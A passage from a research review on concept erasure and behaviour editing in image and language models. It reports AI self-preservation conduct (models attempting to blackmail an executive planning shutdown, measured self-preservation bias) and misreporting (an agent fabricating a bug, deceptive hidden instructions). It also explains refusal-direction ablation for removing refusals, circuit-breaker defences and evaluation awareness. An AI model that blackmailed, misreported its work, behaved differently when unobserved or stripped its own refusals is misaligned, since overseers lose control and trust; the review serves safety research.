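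The edits also removed things they should have kept. Erasing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair, and accuracy on concepts outside the erased set fell from 92% to 53–67%.

Sometimes part of the erased object's description moved to another object. When an edit had erased "bench" and the prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the model drew a wooden bird. The prompt still contained "wooden", and with the bench gone, the bird was the only named object the word could describe. The second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52–61% afterwards.

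Erasing the variants of an object one after another worked better than erasing them together. Even after the researchers erased all 63 variants of "couch" together, the models still drew couches.

### Protecting the neighbours

Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, try to remove more of a concept's variants without harming its neighbours. Their method, PARSE, edits the vectors that carry information from the prompt into the picture:

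1. For every token in the model's vocabulary, measure how it changes the noise prediction. Tokens that steer the picture as the source does, and whose pictures contain the source, go into the erase set. All others go into the retain set.
2. Remove from the erase directions everything that lies along the retain directions, then ablate what is left.
3. Tune a word vector that brings the concept back. If enough of it lies outside both sets of directions, add that part to the erased directions and repeat, up to five times.

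Suppose the direction for "garbage truck" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "tow truck", which should stay, is (1, 0). The part of the garbage truck direction that is perpendicular to the tow truck direction is (0, 0.8), so PARSE deletes only the second coordinate. This protects tow trucks completely, but it also preserves whatever garbage trucks have in common with them. The retain set must be limited in practice because it contains around 40,000 tokens, far more than the vectors have dimensions, and protecting all their directions would leave nothing to erase.

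The table shows how often a classifier found a garbage truck after the edit. The last column gives FID, which measures how much pictures generated from ordinary captions differ from a reference set, so lower is better.

| Method | Direct prompt | Tuned word vector | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 97.1% | 14.23 |
| ESD | 3.2% | 93.8% | 14.43 |
| Anchor | 0.0% | 92.7% | 14.42 |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 9.8% | 16.42 |
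| PARSE | 0.0% | 8.6% | 14.42 |

The anchor method, which Lu and colleagues did not test, behaves like avoidance here. It replaces the truck perfectly on direct prompts, but the truck can still be almost fully recovered, so a clean replacement is weak evidence of erasure. PARSE is about as hard to reverse as STEREO and changes other pictures less, and the edited model still draws tow trucks. But PARSE searches for word vectors during the edit, so a test with tuned word vectors favours it.

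Even an erasure that resists such searches may not last. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that erased concepts can return when someone later fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose, such as learning a new style.

### A ball, a bird and a featureless stick

All these methods treat a concept as a single thing to remove. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) found in *DifFRACT* that different features contribute different parts of an object. They used transcoder features and attribution graphs, as in the Dallas experiments, to study FLUX.1 [schnell], a newer image generator that draws in four steps and processes text and image in two connected streams.

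For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the researchers picked out two sets of five text features. The concept features were active on the words "baseball bat". The context features were active on related words such as "batter" and "glove", and according to the graph, they strongly influenced one of the concept features. The researchers multiplied the activations of one set or the other by −15 and generated 48 pictures for each edit. Annotators judged the pictures without knowing which edit had produced them.

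| Features edited | Bat replaced or gone | Shape kept, identity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| Context | 6.3% | 87.5% |

Editing the concept features often turned the bat into a related object, such as a ball. Editing the context features usually left a plain wooden stick. For the prompt "a bat flying at night", editing the concept features produced a bird, and editing the context features left a flying animal without wings. Editing both sets left a recognisable baseball bat in 2.1% of pictures.

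Multiplying by −15 is a much stronger edit than ablation, so it probably did some general damage. But both edits multiplied five features by the same factor, so general damage is unlikely to explain why one produced a ball and the other a stick. The 87.5% figure is less certain, since it fell to 37.5% when a vision-language model judged the same pictures and classified many of the sticks as bats.

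### Features that hold the alternative down

Removing a dog rarely produces a cat, even though cats are a close neighbour. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and lowers the activity of cat features in the image stream. They tested what this suppressor does with 36 pictures per edit:

- Multiplying the dog features by −60 removed the dog from 29 pictures but produced a cat in only one.
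- Multiplying the suppressor by −60 never produced a cat.
- Multiplying the dog features by −20 and the suppressor by −30 produced a cat in 13.

Mazur and colleagues conclude that switching concepts requires acting on both the concept that is present and whatever suppresses the alternative. They acknowledge that the edits differ in strength as well as in the features involved, and they report no run with the dog features alone at −20. A feature that normally pushes cat features down will also push them up when its sign is reversed, so the joint edit may work partly by adding a cat. Setting the suppressor to zero would test the effect of removing the suppression without pushing the cat features up.

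Colours follow a similar pattern. With the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", suppressing red mostly gave a green apple, the model's default. Amplifying blue had no visible effect, and doing both gave a blue apple in three of five pictures. This differs from Gong and colleagues' results with language models, where adding the new concept alone often displaced the old one, but five pictures of one apple are very little evidence.

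A larger experiment shows that removing a concept can be enough when the prompt already specifies the requested colour. FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one, because features active on the words "stop sign" promote red. Across eight prompts with similar conflicts, the requested colour appeared in 36.2% of pictures. Suppressing one red feature in the image stream raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three text features from its graph raised it to 82.1%. The larger edit destroyed the object in 13.8% of pictures, including all 30 of a blue strawberry, apparently because red is part of how the model represents strawberries.

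The edit also has to come early. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two of the four steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it. By then, the partly drawn picture influences the features far more than the prompt does.

When a prompt asks for something to be absent, amplifying the concept of absence does little. Given the prompt "a room without a cat", FLUX left the cat out of only 8.75% of pictures. Amplifying the features for emptiness raised this to 12.5%, while suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80 pictures.

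## Ablating the refusal direction

A chat model normally gives a recipe for a cake and refuses to help with fraud. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced much of this difference to one direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, projecting the direction out largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too.

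For most of the concepts described so far, a single direction did not work for both adding and removing the concept. One vector rarely made LLaVA describe a giraffe, and amplifying FLUX's features for emptiness did little to keep a cat out of a room. Refusal is an easier target because a chat model is already trained both to comply with requests and to refuse them. An edit only has to change which response the model gives, whereas making LLaVA describe a giraffe requires supplying something the photograph doesn't contain.

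### Where the answers come from

Ablating the refusal direction makes a model answer requests it used to refuse, without adding anything new to the model. Developers train chat models to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, so answering is the default and ablation disables the exception. Similarly, lowering the score of "Austin" left "Dallas" with the highest score. Because the default here is a fluent, relevant reply, the edit looks as if it replaced refusing with helping.

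A model without this training has no such default. Arditi and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to continue text, neither refuse harmful requests nor reliably answer them. However, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, cite work in which base models often refused.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a weak precursor of refusal in the base version of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers also released its earlier training stages. The base model has a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, but its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction is only 0.155, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations rarely exceeded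 0.07. Most of this model's refusal direction therefore formed after the base model was finished.

### Refusing everything

Adding the refusal direction does put something new in the output, but it doesn't make the model refuse as it normally would. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) steered Llama 3 8B towards refusal and asked it for five things to keep in mind when considering a career change. The model gave a well-formed refusal, but its reason was unrelated to the question: "I can't provide personal advice, nor will I encourage illegal or harmful behavior."

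Joad and colleagues measured how indiscriminate such refusals are. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The model responded appropriately to 49–52% of all prompts, about the same as if it had refused everything.

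The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model emphasise that it was not a person. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. In this report's terms, these edits install the form of a refusal but not the judgement about when to refuse.

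The 11 directions also have something in common. Ablating a direction that Joad and colleagues computed from one kind of refusal usually stopped only a minority of refusals across all kinds, and never more than 14.1% on Gemma. Ablating a direction computed from all 11 kinds together stopped 87.1% on Qwen 7B, 69.5% on Llama 3 8B and 81.1% on Gemma. An analysis of features similarly showed a small set of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few.

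The paper says that ablating the general safety direction made refusals on safety grounds collapse, but this doesn't fit the test across all kinds, where ablating the same direction stopped only 2–14% of refusals of harmful prompts. The evidence for a shared component is stronger than the evidence about what any one of the 11 directions does alone.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that could each control refusal. A direction that controls refusal therefore needn't be the only one that does, or all that a model uses to decide whether to refuse.

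### Zero and the neutral value

Arora and colleagues mostly use mean ablation because zero is not always a neutral value. Marshall and colleagues make the same point about the refusal direction, where a model's typical value may be nonzero even when it is answering normally.

Suppose activations measure 4 units along the refusal direction for harmless requests and 10 for harmful ones (these numbers are invented). Ablation sets both to 0, which is further from the harmful value than 4 is. Adding 6 units raises the harmless value to 10 and the harmful value to 16, so unlike with ablation, the result depends on the starting value.

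Marshall and colleagues instead measure the amount of refusal from a reference point v₀, such as the average activation when the model doesn't refuse:

α = r·(v − v₀) / |r|²

Here v is the activation and r is the average activation with refusal minus the average without it. In the example, r is 6 units long, so α is 0 at 4 units and 1 at 10. Ordinary ablation gives α = −4/6, or about −0.67. Such a function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. The constant comes from v₀, and ignoring it means assuming that the neutral value is zero.

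The most striking evidence comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model that carries information through the text in a running state instead of using attention. After ordinary ablation, it answered a harmful request with a string of digits, symbols and word fragments. When Marshall and colleagues instead set the activation to the non-refusing average, the text was coherent. This evidence is limited to one model, and they print its output for only one prompt. Zero seems to have been close enough to neutral for ablation to work in Arditi and colleagues' 13 models, but under the affine account this won't necessarily be true of other models.

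It might also explain why one variant of the ablation made OLMo-3 refuse more often. Reblitz-Richardson found that the model's refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. It refused 33 requests it had answered before and answered 17 it had refused. Ablating five random directions changed none of its decisions. If some requests normally have a value below zero along the refusal direction, setting that value to zero moves them towards refusal, while it moves requests with positive values away from refusal. Reblitz-Richardson does not test this explanation.

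### Refused, coherent and direct

The string of digits from the recurrent model was not a refusal, so a test that only counts refusals would record the ablation as a success. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), for example, calculates the compliance rate as 1 minus the refusal rate and treats it as the rate at which a model produces unsafe outputs.

Arditi and colleagues scored refusal and safety separately. In one of their tests, ablation lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 1%, but a classifier still judged 15% of the replies safe. At least 14% of the replies were therefore judged safe even though they were not refusals.

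Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, which describes a defence against the removal of refusals, give a better way to sort such replies. They point out that a harm score counts evasive, off-topic and garbled replies as safe, so a broken model can look well defended. They therefore also measure whether replies are coherent and whether they are direct. Together with refusal, this gives three questions to ask about each reply:

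| Did the model refuse? | Is the text coherent? | Does it address the request directly? | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A refusal |
| No | Yes | Yes | An answer |
| No | Yes | No | An evasion or a change of subject |
| No | No | No | Broken text |

Incoherent text makes both defences and ablation look more effective than they are. Tests of a defence count it as safe, while tests of ablation that check only for refusals count it as compliance. According to Brugere and colleagues, earlier evaluations of such defences had reported coherence only once and had never reported directness.

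Some results look different when judged by the three questions. In OLMo-3, all 17 replies that no longer refused began by agreeing and then steered away from the request, so they were coherent but not direct. Reblitz-Richardson tried three refusal directions on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. One removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The other two produced coherent non-refusals in 4% and 0% of cases.

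A coherent, direct answer can still be wrong. The questions distinguish answers from evasions, but they don't measure whether an answer is useful.

### What the edited model still represents

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still be able to tell right from wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on three models by ablating the refusal direction and training new probes to detect moral content in the activations. The models also judged 48 moral scenarios by choosing between fixed answers.

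| Model | Refusal rate, before → after | Probe accuracy after | Moral judgement accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 100% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 100% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 100% | 75% → 60.4% |

The probes were perfectly accurate both before and after the edit. Perfect scores could miss a small loss, but they rule out the edit having made moral content unreadable. For OLMo and Qwen, the changes in judgement were within the range produced by random directions of matched size.

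In Llama, by contrast, ablation only about halved refusals, and the model's judgement became less accurate. Random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 75%, so the loss is specific to the refusal direction. At half strength, ablation had already lowered judgement accuracy by 8.3 percentage points while the refusal rate was still 90%, so a test that measured only refusals would have shown no effect.

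Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal depends on broad moral information in Llama, but mainly on a narrower signal of harm in OLMo. The evidence comes from pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. Copying activations from one request to its partner shifts the model towards or away from refusal. Copying only the part that lay along moral directions reproduced 85% of this effect in Llama and 43% in OLMo. If Reblitz-Richardson is right, removing the refusal direction from Llama would also remove information that the model uses for moral judgement.

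This explanation fits the results, but it rests on very few models, which differ in size, training data and design. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the link between a narrow signal and easy removal as a correlation.

Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* summarises a study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for the two, and reports that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safeguards, has suppressed the refusal. Arditi and colleagues' edited models could also still produce standard refusal phrases. By the definitions used here, the edit is suppression, because the model responds differently to harmful requests but keeps much of what it needs to recognise them and to write a refusal.

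### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model has to choose between refusing and answering before it writes its first word, but a reasoning model can choose later because it writes a chain of thought first. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four reasoning models, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain agreed much more than replies that shared only the prompt, so the reasoning itself affects whether the model refuses.

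Small differences in that reasoning can determine whether the model complies. In one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on the same request, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the shift toward compliance or refusal was usually more gradual. When Reblitz-Richardson started that model's reasoning about each of seven harmless requests with an argument that the request was dangerous, the model refused all seven.

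Ablating a refusal direction increased compliance with harmful requests in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also did more damage, typically lowering scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5–30% of their original value. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

The scores may also be lower because a small disturbance can grow over the many steps of a chain of thought, as when "Beach" derailed the swap from Minnesota to Florida. If so, they could fall even if refusal and reasoning do not share a direction.

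Yamaguchi and colleagues increased GPT-OSS-20B's compliance, while Reblitz-Richardson failed to remove the model's refusals and keep its output coherent. These results are hard to compare because the two studies used different directions and prompts. But Yamaguchi and colleagues' compliance score also depends on how specific and convincing a reply is, so incoherent text would not score highly just because it wasn't a refusal.

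### Reports about injected concepts

Refusal ablation can also change behaviour not obviously related to harmful requests. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that this might happen, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In control trials, they injected nothing.

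| Gemma 3 27B | Detects an injection | Detects it and names the concept | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction intact | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The researchers had suspected that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which would make them answer "no" even when their activations distinguish the two kinds of trial. They also tested this by fine-tuning models on replies that affirmed such states, and detection rose there too.

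Both correct detections and false alarms increased, while the share of detections in which the model also named the right concept stayed at roughly two in five. This is consistent with the edit making the model more likely to report what it could already detect. If so, refusal had been suppressing an existing ability, much as one feature in FLUX suppressed the features for cats.

The base version of Gemma reported injections in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. The ablated chat model could still distinguish the two cases, so ablation did not simply return the model to its state before chat training. However, ablation made the model's text less coherent when concepts were injected more strongly, so the researchers compared the models using a weaker injection.

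## Safety interventions meant to redirect behaviour

A safety intervention can suppress a bad behaviour or redirect the model to a specified good one. Redirection requires installing the good behaviour as well as removing the bad one. Suppose a coding assistant tends to hide failed tests from its users. Suppression stops it from hiding them, but it might then write an empty report or refuse the task. With redirection, it tells the user which tests failed.

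Measuring only the bad behaviour doesn't show whether the good behaviour has replaced it. If the share of reports that hide failures falls from 30% to 2% (invented numbers), the other 98% could be honest or empty. A developer who promises redirection therefore also has to measure how often the good behaviour appears.

### Rerouting harmful answers

An influential method from 2024 promised only suppression. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues trained models so that harmful text would no longer produce its usual activations. For harmful text, the loss is

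max(0, cos(h₀, h))

where h₀ is the original model's activation and h is the new model's. The loss reaches zero as soon as the two are perpendicular, wherever h then points. A second loss keeps the activations for harmless text close to the original ones. The researchers call this representation rerouting, although the new route has no destination.

When an attack gets a rerouted model to start a harmful answer, the text often becomes incoherent or repetitive. Zou and colleagues mention rerouting towards a refusal direction instead, but left this to later work. The unlearning method ReVa does something similar by training a model towards a direction taken from its own refusals. Broken text is enough if the only aim is to keep harmful instructions from the user. But as Brugere and colleagues pointed out about defences of this kind, a harm score counts garbled replies as safe, so it can't show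 whether the model has learned to refuse.

### Real packages in place of invented ones

Models that write code sometimes tell users to install software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these invented names and wait for someone to install it. Stopping the model from naming such packages removes this danger, but the user still needs a real package that does the job.

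Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to provide a replacement behaviour through unlearning. They start from a dilemma they credit to Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*. Aggressive unlearning makes the model less useful, while cautious unlearning leaves it fluent enough to fill the gap with new inventions. Tan and colleagues train the model to give a safe fallback answer, such as "I'm not sure". This gives the model an honest replacement, but it doesn't finish the user's program.

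Spracklen and colleagues' method, Adaptive Unlearning, has the model write answers, then checks every package name in them against PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Training raises the probability of real package names, lowers the probability of invented ones with a form of NPO, and applies the ordinary training loss to all other tokens. An early version without this last part badly damaged the model's coding ability. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it, so that training doesn't just fix a few particular questions.

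The researchers trained two DeepSeek code models on 20 prompts and tested them on 40 rewordings. They chose prompts that provoked many inventions, so the starting rates are higher than in normal use. The coding score is an average over four standard benchmarks.

| Training | 7B: names that are invented | 7B: coding score | 16B: names that are invented | 16B: coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
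| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| Real names raised only | 12.1% | 68.1 | 24.1% | 64.0 |
| Invented names lowered only | 12.4% | 68.7 | 7.1% | 62.0 |
| Both | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

On the 7B model, raising the probability of real names while lowering that of invented ones works far better than doing either alone. Spracklen and colleagues explain that raising real names doesn't directly lower invented ones, while lowering invented names doesn't train the model on what to write instead. This is plausible, but the combined run used a learning rate five times as high as the partial runs and continued to a much later checkpoint, so some of its advantage may come from more training. On the 16B model, the run that only lowered invented names also trained for a long time, and it nearly matched the combined run. The clearest benefit of adding real names there was a much smaller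 loss of coding ability.

The best evidence of replacement comes from a single prompt, which asks for a web framework that supports two standards, WSGI and ASGI. At first the model was likely to recommend packages named "wsgi" and "asgi", which the index check marked as invented. During training, the probabilities of these names fell towards zero, while those of "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" rose from almost nothing to near certainty. Uvicorn is a sensible choice for part of the task. Wsgiref has long come with Python, so users don't need to install it.

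That example also shows that the main score doesn't measure whether a package suits the task. The score is the share of named packages that don't exist, so a model that recommended the same famous package for every task would score perfectly. The coding benchmarks don't test the model's recommendations. The results therefore show that invented names became rarer and real ones took a larger share, but not how often the user got the right package.

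Specifying a replacement also carries a risk that plain suppression doesn't. If an attacker registers an invented package name before the developer copies the index, the check classifies the name as real, and training then reinforces the malicious package. Spracklen and colleagues warn that nothing in the training process would reveal this mistake.

### Training what a model would say if asked

A coding model can learn real package names because a program can check them. Honest conduct is harder to specify, since the right action depends on the situation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, an indirect way to teach it. Earlier concept swaps, such as spider for ant, suggested that a model reasons with representations of words it might say. If so, changing what the model would say about a situation might also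 change what it does there.

The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as follows:

1. They took 10,000 task prompts, let the model start on each task, and cut it off at a random turn.
2. They added a question that asks the model to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next.
3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection of two to four paragraphs.
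4. They removed the principles from the text and trained the model on the reflection alone.

The training never rewarded good conduct in the task itself, and the tests never asked the model to reflect. In one test, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one by editing the source code. The model then had to write a short progress report. The test covered 27 such cases, with five reports each. A score of 0 meant the report openly admitted the fabrication, and 1 meant it presented the bug as real.

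The other test had 100 role-plays with five answers each. Each role came with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. An answer scored 0 if the model refused and told the user about the instruction, 0.5 if it neither followed nor disclosed the instruction, and 1 if it followed it. Both scales measure redirection directly, because a model can't reach 0 by saying nothing or producing gibberish. Most of the improvement came from more open admissions in the first test and more refusals with disclosure in the second.

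The researchers then used the Jacobian lens to find words that had become more active while the trained model read the test prompts, including "ethical", "honestly" and "truth". They deleted the directions for 176 such words in the fabrication test and 63 in the role-plays, in both the original and the trained model.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original model, directions deleted | Trained model, directions deleted |
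|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The effect of the deletion is evidence that training installed something in the model. Lower dishonesty scores alone could also mean that the model's tendency to deceive had weakened, but then deleting the directions for "ethical" and "honestly" would not be expected to bring the dishonesty back. The same deletion left the original model's score at 0.25, so it doesn't make every model dishonest about fabricated bugs. The trained model must have been using something in those directions that the original model lacked or didn't use.

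In the role-plays, the return from 0.05 to 0.23 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same deletion also made the original model worse. The trained model scored 0.33 better than the original with all directions intact and 0.25 better with the directions deleted from both, so about three quarters of the gain survived. In the fabrication test, the gain shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. The researchers suggest that the remaining improvement in the role-plays depends on words outside their list or on changes that the lens can't detect.

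The original model is also an imperfect control. Because the ethical words are more active in the trained model, deleting them changes its activations more. A better control would be the trained model with equally active directions for unrelated words deleted. The researchers also chose the words from the same prompts they used to measure the effect, and had only 27 cases of fabrication. They don't yet know how widely the method works, or whether it can install anything more specific than a habit of considering ethical principles.

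The deletion also suggests that reflection training never erased the old behaviour. In the fabrication test, the deletion returned the trained model almost to its original level of dishonesty, without any training in dishonesty. Reflection training seems to have added something that outweighs the old tendency, much as an edited fact can override an original that is still in the weights.

### Removing the thought that a situation is fake

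Tests of honesty or restraint are less informative if the model recognises them as tests, because it may behave well for that reason. Researchers can check for this by removing the recognition and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The edit has no stated target, although the researchers hope the model will act as it would in a real situation.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this kind of intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test, the model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair, which gives it both a motive and the means for blackmail. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that earlier Claude models sometimes attempted blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never does. As Sonnet 4.5 reads the early part of the prompt, the Jacobian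 lens shows "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers collected about 30 words and word fragments that express artificiality, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They ablated the directions for these words at every token position in the middle layers, then ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The model said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71% without the edit. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. If the edit had no effect and the runs were independent, the probability that all 13 attempts would occur in the edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000. The runs share six prompts, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

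In most of the edited runs, the model still declined, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. But the edit did reveal a tendency towards blackmail that the unedited model had never shown in this test.

Deleting a model's directions for artificiality could leave it believing that the situation is real, even though the edit adds no direction for "real". The emails describe a company, an affair and an imminent shutdown as facts, and a model with no reason to doubt them will take them at face value. Belief in the story would then be the default, just as answering is the default for a chat model whose refusal direction has been removed.

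Some of the edited model's reasoning treats the shutdown as a genuine threat, which looks like belief that the scenario is real. But a reader absorbed in a novel may also worry about a character without thinking the character exists. An installed belief should affect the model's other decisions and answers too. Researchers could test for one by asking the edited model whether the executive exists, or by checking whether it takes precautions that would make sense only if real people were involved. The blackmail rate can't show whether the model holds this belief, because a model that never considers whether the emails are real could produce the same 13 attempts.

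The fall from 71% to 3% could overstate how much of the model's recognition of the test was removed. Each direction in the Jacobian lens represents a tendency to say a particular word, so deleting the directions for "fake" and "scenario" should make the model use those words less even if it still recognises the test. The model's behaviour also changed, which shows that the edit affected more than vocabulary, but not how much of the recognition disappeared.

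A different edit partly avoids this problem. The same researchers found a feature that is active on invented science stories and on the blackmail prompt. Its lens words include "fraud" and "suspicious". When they suppressed it, the model called the situation a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. They identified the feature partly from the texts that activate it, so it seems to track suspicious content as well as the words for it.

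### Silence about tests is not belief

Other models can also represent a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. In every one, a probe at the best layer distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary conversations well above chance, yet at least 93.9% of the model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. For individual prompts, the probe's score barely correlated with what the model said (below 0.19 in every model and layer). If a model mentions tests less often after an intervention, that is therefore poor evidence that its belief has changed.

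A direct check requires knowing when a model has recognised a test without saying so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to build a model that would make this visible. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The sign in its answers was meant to show when it had recognised a test without mentioning it.

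Mentioning evaluation did make the sign more common. In ordinary user conversations, it appeared in 14.8% of answers when the prompt only identified the model as a member of the fictional family, and in 62.1% when the prompt also described the conversation as an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and a separate model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these worked reliably. This seems to conflict with a result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where a simple score based on "fictional" and "simulation" did well on Claude Opus 4.6. Moments flagged as test-aware scored higher than unflagged ones in about 85% of pairwise comparisons. But the flags came from another interpretability tool,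 so the 85% measures agreement between two tools.

When the system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated, the sign appeared in 94.3% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but in only 0.4% of answers in scenarios from the same family as the blackmail test. Either the model disregarded the statement in those scenarios or it failed to add the sign, in which case some of the labels that the tools failed to predict may have been wrong.

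### Different models, different effects

Removing a model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always expose worse behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to suppress this awareness in two open models, to see whether it had been masking a bias towards their own survival. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppression left the measured bias almost unchanged, while steering the model towards awareness lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the bias from 33.2%, to 22.4% in one case and 27.0% in the other.

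The paper presents this as evidence against hidden bias. Another explanation for the Nemotron result is that there was very little awareness to remove. Words about testing appeared at a rate of only 0.8% before the edit, whereas Sonnet 4.5's output had called the blackmail scenario a test in 71% of runs. In the Qwen model, opposite edits both lowered the score, so the disturbance itself may be the cause, or the difference may be noise. This model's results vary a lot, according to the paper.

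An edit that makes a situation seem more real can also change harmful behaviour directly. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested steering methods on Kimi-K2.5, an open model that often recognises tests. Of four methods copied from Anthropic's reports on its Claude models, only a direction contrasting fiction with reality worked, and it changed harmfulness as well as awareness. Another direction, derived from nudging the model to think about evaluation, could raise or lower awareness but reduced harm at every strength. So when behaviour changes after such an edit, the cause may be the direction's link with harm rather than the model's view of the situation.

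This could apply to the 13 blackmail attempts too. The words were chosen for artificiality, but the directions for "fake" and "sham" may overlap with directions for deceit, which a model might use when judging whether an action is wrong. The experiment compared the edited model with the unedited one. Ablating the same number of equally active but unrelated directions would measure the effect of general disturbance. Ablating words for deceit that have nothing to do with tests would measure the effect of the overlap.

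A more direct approach is to make the test more realistic, which gives the model evidence that the situation is real instead of only removing a reason to doubt it. In another experiment with Opus 4.6, the researchers rewrote evaluation prompts to look like ordinary use, without changing the task. The awareness score fell on all 11 sets of prompts, and the fall was statistically clear on eight. Rewriting didn't eliminate the model's recognition of tests either.

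It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 says significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, but the company has so far seen "only modest behavioral effects".

### Keeping a bad trait from forming

Developers can also prevent a habit from forming instead of changing it after training. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can have wide side effects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

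In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues computed directions for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. Each direction is the difference between a model's average activations with and without the trait. Subtracting a direction after fine-tuning to suppress its trait sometimes reduced the model's general ability. Adding the direction during fine-tuning and then removing it worked better. The added direction already supplied the trait, so training changed the weights less to produce it. The main experiments measured how much the bad traits fell and how well the model retained its abilities, but didn't specify a good trait to replace each bad one. A model that has stopped flattering people may therefore give useful criticism or may just be blunt.

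Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes unwanted directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. When models were trained on insecure code, the method made malicious answers about ten times rarer, while the models still learned to write the code. That result measures the removal of unwanted behaviour. The researchers also tested whether models learned the intended rule, using multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue always agreed with the intended answer during training but no longer did in the test. A model that had only lost the cue would have to guess, so correct answers are evidence that it had learned the intended rule. The method often increased the number of correct answers.

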